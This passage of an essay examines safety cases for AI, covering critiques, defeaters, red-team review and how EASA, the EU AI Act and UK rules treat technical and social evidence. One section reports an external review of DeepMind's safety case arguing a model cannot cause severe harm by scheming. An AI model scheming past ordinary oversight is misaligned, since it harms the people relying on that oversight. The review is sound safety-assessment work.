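Leveson argues that the format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away anything else. A BIG case could make this worse, because it has more boxes to fill and an ethical conclusion that the company would like to advertise. Barrett and colleagues also warn that language models can produce safety documents that look coherent even though nobody in the organisation understands the risks.

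Defenders reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety throughout a system's life, and that the document only records that thinking. Habli and colleagues call this mindset the approach's greatest strength, and they are probably right that the Nimrod team lacked it. But defenders can say the mindset was missing whenever a safety case fails, which makes the approach hard to refute. It is also unclear how much the document contributes, since an organisation with the right mindset might have been safe without one.

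A better reply is that organisations can build opposition into the process, for example by recording doubts in the safety case itself. Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim a defeater. For the AI Clinician, one defeater would be that the training records may include dying patients whose doctors had decided not to treat their low blood pressure. The team must then answer the defeater or have someone explicitly accept the remaining risk.

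Buhl and colleagues propose another way, in which the writer first sends the safety case to a red team, a group whose job is to find flaws in it. The decision-maker would see the case only if the red team approved it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. As Leveson recommends, they tried to show that the system was not safe. To limit groupthink, they read the case separately before discussing it.

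The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found serious gaps. The case did not define "severe harm", describe the system or say which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. It also gave little support for its premise that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The incident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. Because it was an accident, though, it does not show that a scheming model could cause severe harm without stealth.

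The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, they argued that tests of the model cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and how it works. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical of a related idea, the risk case, in which a team argues that a system is dangerous. They note that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. But its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, whereas the DeepMind review suggests that an opposing argument is useful as a challenge to a safety case, with each side having to answer the other.

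### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, and that critics are right about the lack of robust evidence. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes a passage that makes the same point but adds that most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners' opinions carry some weight because they have seen how the work is done. But many of them also make their living from it, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might also have called safety cases effective in 2005, the year before the crash.

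The effect of safety cases is hard to measure, partly because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases then halve the rate. Over the next 20 years, we would expect one accident instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if safety cases prevented every accident, we would need 30 years without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. By then, the industry's equipment, training and probably its regulator would also have changed, and those changes could explain the lower rate.

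Researchers could test the more modest claim that writing a safety case helps people notice more hazards, though the results would not prove that safety cases save lives. They could give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it, ask half the teams to write a safety case and the other half to use their normal process, and count how many hazards each team finds. To test BIG, some of the hazards should depend on both the machine and the people around it, like the one in Tempe.

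The lack of evidence for safety cases is a reason to rely on them cautiously. A hospital should not use an untested tool just because its safety case is well written. But the alternatives also lack strong evidence, and a hospital without safety cases would still need some way to decide whether its test results, staffing and patients' views together justify using the tool.

### Who can review all of it?

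A reviewer of a complete sepsis case would need to understand reinforcement learning, intensive care, human factors and distributive justice, and hardly anyone understands all four. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case had experience in safety engineering, machine learning, model testing and AI governance, and needed about four person-months for one round of review of one argument. A hospital's review would also need doctors, nurses and patients.

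BIG's separate arguments make it easier to divide the work between specialists, but each specialist might approve one argument while nobody checks the links between them. A machine learning expert might accept a rate of 8% for sudden dose changes because the requirement allows it. A doctor might accept the requirement assuming that a nurse will confirm every change, without knowing that the unit has cut its night staff. Someone therefore has to check the links by following a few hazards from the ethics argument down to the test results and back.

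The person who makes the final decision also has to rely on other people's understanding. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this person write a short assurance case about their own understanding, including what they do not understand and whether it matters. To support it, they would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it when something changes. For example, a hospital director might have to predict how the sepsis tool's error rate would change if the unit lost a third of its nurses. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind for their imaginary robot company but have not yet tried them on anyone. Writing the tests still led members of their team to admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped build.

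## What regulators and standards ask for

Reviewing a complete safety case takes a mixed team and several months, so many organisations will do it only if somebody requires it. Some rules require organisations to submit technical and social evidence to one authority, which makes a single decision. Others require both kinds of evidence but let different people write and check each kind in separate files. Many rules cover only technical evidence or only social evidence.

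| Rules | How they treat the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European guidance and proposed rules on AI in aviation | Both kinds in one approval | Not binding |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | One authorisation, with a narrow social test | Law, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for listed uses by public services | Separate files from the maker and the user | Law, with these duties starting in December 2027 |
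| UK defence policy on AI (JSP 936) | A safety case and a separate ethical risk assessment | Internal policy since November 2024 |
| Clinical safety standards for health software in England | Technical and human-centred evidence in linked safety cases, ethics elsewhere | Mandatory |
| ISO and IEC documents on functional safety and AI | Almost entirely technical | Voluntary |
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical | Voluntary |

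### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. In a March 2024 concept paper, it set out what it expects from anyone seeking approval for a machine learning system that assists people or works alongside them. The last column below applies this guidance to a hypothetical camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway.

| Part of the guidance | What the applicant must show | For the landing aid |
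|---|---|---|
| Safety and security assessment | What the system is for, what happens if it fails, and how attackers could exploit it | How often a wrong runway position could go unnoticed |
| Ethics-based assessment | The system does not manipulate users or invite overreliance, handles personal data lawfully, and avoids unfair bias | Pilots in tests still notice when the display is wrong |
| Learning assurance | The data suit the operating context, and the trained model works on new data | The images cover night, rain and snow at the approved airports |
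| Explainability | Engineers and investigators can find out why the system gave an output, and users get the explanations they need in time | A recorder keeps the images, and the display shows when the system is unsure |
| Human factors | People and AI can share the work, and people can detect and recover from errors | Pilots can take over at any point in the approach |
| Safety risk mitigation | Extra protection covers what learning assurance and explainability could not show | The aid switches itself off in snow |

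EASA lets applicants use extra protections to make up for some gaps in learning assurance, but not to replace any part of the safety, security or ethics assessments. For example, if an applicant has too few images of snowy runways, a monitor that turns the aid off in snow may fill the gap. But if tests show that pilots stop looking out of the window, the applicant cannot use the monitor to offset that.

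The technical and social evidence overlap most directly on overreliance. EASA's objective on this appears in the ethics assessment, but EASA expects applicants to support it by testing whether users can still oversee the system. The applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating overreliance, which is too strict. In the medical experiments on wrong advice, every group followed at least some of the AI's errors, so hardly any advisory tool could meet this objective if EASA applied it literally. A minimum share of AI errors that users must catch would be easier to test. EASA may be heading in this direction, because slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) show overreliance moving to the human factors part.

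The guidance on fairness is weaker. EASA tells applicants to consider the detailed fairness questions if an effect on people has "safety relevance". If an AI planner sent more night flights over one town, the residents would lose sleep, but the applicant could argue that this has no safety relevance and skip the questions. An ethics argument like PRAISE would have to include these residents.

Applicants must also plan which data to record in the years after approval, then set measures, thresholds and review periods that would show whether the design assumptions still hold. These resemble the safety performance indicators that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

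None of this is binding yet, although EASA can already use the guidance in individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal that responds to the AI Act and would create EASA's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal contains only general requirements. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), would connect them to the rules for each area of aviation. That is a large job because EASA's terms of reference list separate regulations for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others.

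Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The guidance is expanding to systems that people may not supervise. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that covers "advanced automation", in which the user may be remote or absent. Testing whether users can oversee the system makes little sense if there are no users. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible in such cases, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

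EASA also surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 about what they would accept, and money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that EASA was preparing a survey of the public. Passengers bear most of the risk, so their answers should matter more for ethical acceptability than the professionals'. But a general survey cannot show whether passengers would accept a particular system.

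### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. Four of the duties for high-risk systems matter most here:

| Duty | Who owes it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable |
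| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Both | The provider makes it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system. The deployer assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so. |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong |

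As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

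Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendments softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

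The missing standards matter because a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Whoever writes the standard may therefore decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate", which is partly a value judgement. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission for more openness about how standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

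### Where the provider's file and the deployer's assessment miss each other

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys an AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The provider's file shows that the tool is accurate as long as a nurse reviews every "low urgency" result within ten minutes. The provider tested this with a well-staffed department. In its rights assessment, the hospital notes that patients who speak little of the local language might get the wrong priority, and describes the nurse's review as the safeguard.

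At night, one nurse is on duty and 20 "low urgency" results arrive each hour. Each review takes three minutes, so the reviews alone would fill the hour. The provider's and the hospital's files could both look complete even though the provider doesn't know the rota and the hospital has described the safeguard without measuring it.

The Act does provide some connections. The hospital must assign reviewers and give them enough support, and it must base its rights assessment partly on the provider's information. But Article 27 requires the hospital to send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, not to the provider. The hospital must also monitor the tool and report certain risks to the provider, but those reports come after patients have started to rely on the tool.

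The AI Act does not require a rights assessment for many safety-critical systems. Article 27, which sets the requirement, applies only to the uses in Annex III and exempts critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. A sepsis tool for intensive care would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device rather than an Annex III use, so the hospital would not have to write one. The provider must still consider risks to rights. Under the amended Article 43, an assessor who checks the device under medical law also checks it against the AI Act's requirements. This joint approval covers the product but cannot show whether a particular hospital has enough nurses.

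Cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment fall largely outside the Act's direct duties. When the EU writes rules for these sectors, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, human oversight and accuracy, but not the deployer's rights assessment. A robo-taxi company would therefore not have to carry out a rights assessment just because its cars drive themselves.

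The 2026 amendments moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union calls these "health and safety requirements", although they must reflect parts of the AI Act that also protect fundamental rights. It is unclear how the Commission will handle cases such as a physically safe warehouse robot whose cameras record workers all day.

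### Defence, driverless cars and health software in Britain

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns five principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) into duties for project teams. Each part of defence must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to more senior people. The ministry's safety standard separately requires a safety case.

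The ministry often decides what to buy, how to train people and how to use the system, so it can check a project's assumptions about operators more easily than a medical software company can. But it also wrote the policy, and its officials and ministers decide which risks to accept. The people most likely to suffer from a targeting error cannot comment on the assessment.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a value judgement part of approving driverless cars in Great Britain. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. They must first consult representatives of businesses, road users and road safety groups. The government began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025.

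These aims would not rule out a service that makes roads safer overall but shifts some risk onto pedestrians, as the imaginary robo-taxis did. Ministers could add a principle about who bears the risk, and that example is a good reason to.

The Act covers handover in more detail. If a car can ask a person to take control, its authorisation must ensure that the person can perceive the request and has enough time to respond, and that the car stays safe if nobody responds. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, as in Tempe, would not give enough time. When deciding whether to permit a driverless passenger service, the authority must also consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers.

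In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to keep a list of hazards and write a clinical safety case. A second standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, to do the same for their own setting. Each manufacturer and organisation must have a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician trained in managing risk.

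This arrangement could catch the problem with the night nurse. The manufacturer's safety case would list the ten-minute review as a control, and the hospital's officer would have to ask whether the department can provide it. The check still depends on the officer knowing the rota and having authority to delay the launch. Neither standard directly covers fairness or consent. The hospital deals with these mostly through data protection and equality law, so a clinical safety officer could approve a tool while a colleague was still investigating whether it discriminates.

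### Standards for ethics and for functional safety

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. A team studies where people will use the system, asks those affected what they value, ranks these values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace. For a care robot, independence might become a requirement that users can refuse help. The standard does not prescribe which values should take priority or how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow it and still build something that many people would reject.

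Functional safety engineers ask whether the parts of a system that are supposed to prevent harm will work when needed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, helps them decide how far their existing methods apply to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, technology that they can assure with additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also classifies the ways a system can use AI. For example, if a delivery drone has a separate boundary monitor, the AI that steers the drone is not a safety function, but bad steering makes the monitor intervene more often. A network that decides when a car brakes for a pedestrian is a safety function and needs much stronger evidence.

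ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles in more detail. Neither document helps engineers decide whether pedestrians should accept the remaining risk.

A care robot's developers could use both kinds of standard, but they would have to reconcile them. IEEE 7000 might lead to a rule that the robot respects a refusal for four minutes, while the safety engineers assume that it always calls for help within two minutes. Each team could follow its own standard correctly and miss the conflict. Separate committees write the standards, so developers cannot assume they are compatible. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to request standards that help companies meet the Act and product law jointly, which may help with regulated products.

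### One approval or several?

A single approval is easiest to justify when a technical claim depends on a social one. With the triage tool, each organisation could truthfully say it had done its part. An authority responsible for approving the tool in that hospital would have to ask whether the nurse can do the reviews, and would clearly be to blame if it didn't.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, offer a framework for combining technical and social assurance from the early stages of a design. They rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, human factors, accountability and efficiency. They warn that leaving areas until later can lead to missed hazards and expensive redesigns. They tried the framework on an AI that helps air traffic controllers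 sequence aircraft, but the system was still in development, so the trial cannot show that the framework prevents accidents.

The rating scheme also shows a danger of combining everything. A "tolerable" result can pass if trade-offs with other areas justify it, so an airport could defend mediocre accountability by pointing to shorter delays. A separate regulator responsible only for protecting people's rights would have no reason to accept that trade-off.

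Another advantage of separate regulators is that each can specialise. An aviation engineer may be a poor judge of indirect discrimination, and an equality lawyer could easily miss a flaw in a braking system. Separation also helps if a company gains too much influence over one regulator, because another can still refuse approval.

*An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt's review of more than 300 sources, finds that technically focused assurance misses wider social effects and that fragmented regulation adds to risk. The first finding supports assessing technical and social risks together. The second is weaker evidence for this, because the fragmentation it describes is mainly between the EU, the United States and China. It does not show that a country with separate safety and equality regulators should merge them.

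The 2026 amendments to the AI Act keep the regulators separate but make some of them more dependent on each other. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a company's files under the Act by asking the market surveillance authority, which must supply or obtain them without undue delay. This gives the two regulators a reason to talk, but it could slow down an urgent discrimination case. The rights bodies can still go to the company directly where other laws allow it.

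Nobody seems to have compared accident or discrimination rates under joint and separate approval, so the choice between them has to be based on argument. A single decision that draws on several independent reviews is probably better. For the triage tool, the provider, the hospital's safety officer and a rights specialist would each sign a short list of shared assumptions, including how many results a nurse must review at night. The rights specialist could block the launch on matters within their remit, and a named person would decide the rest and publish any objections. This would take extra time, and a cautious specialist could delay a tool that would save lives, so the law should set a deadline and allow an appeal.

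Enforcement after launch should stay separate from approval, because a patient who thinks the tool discriminated against them needs to be able to complain to an office other than the one that approved it.
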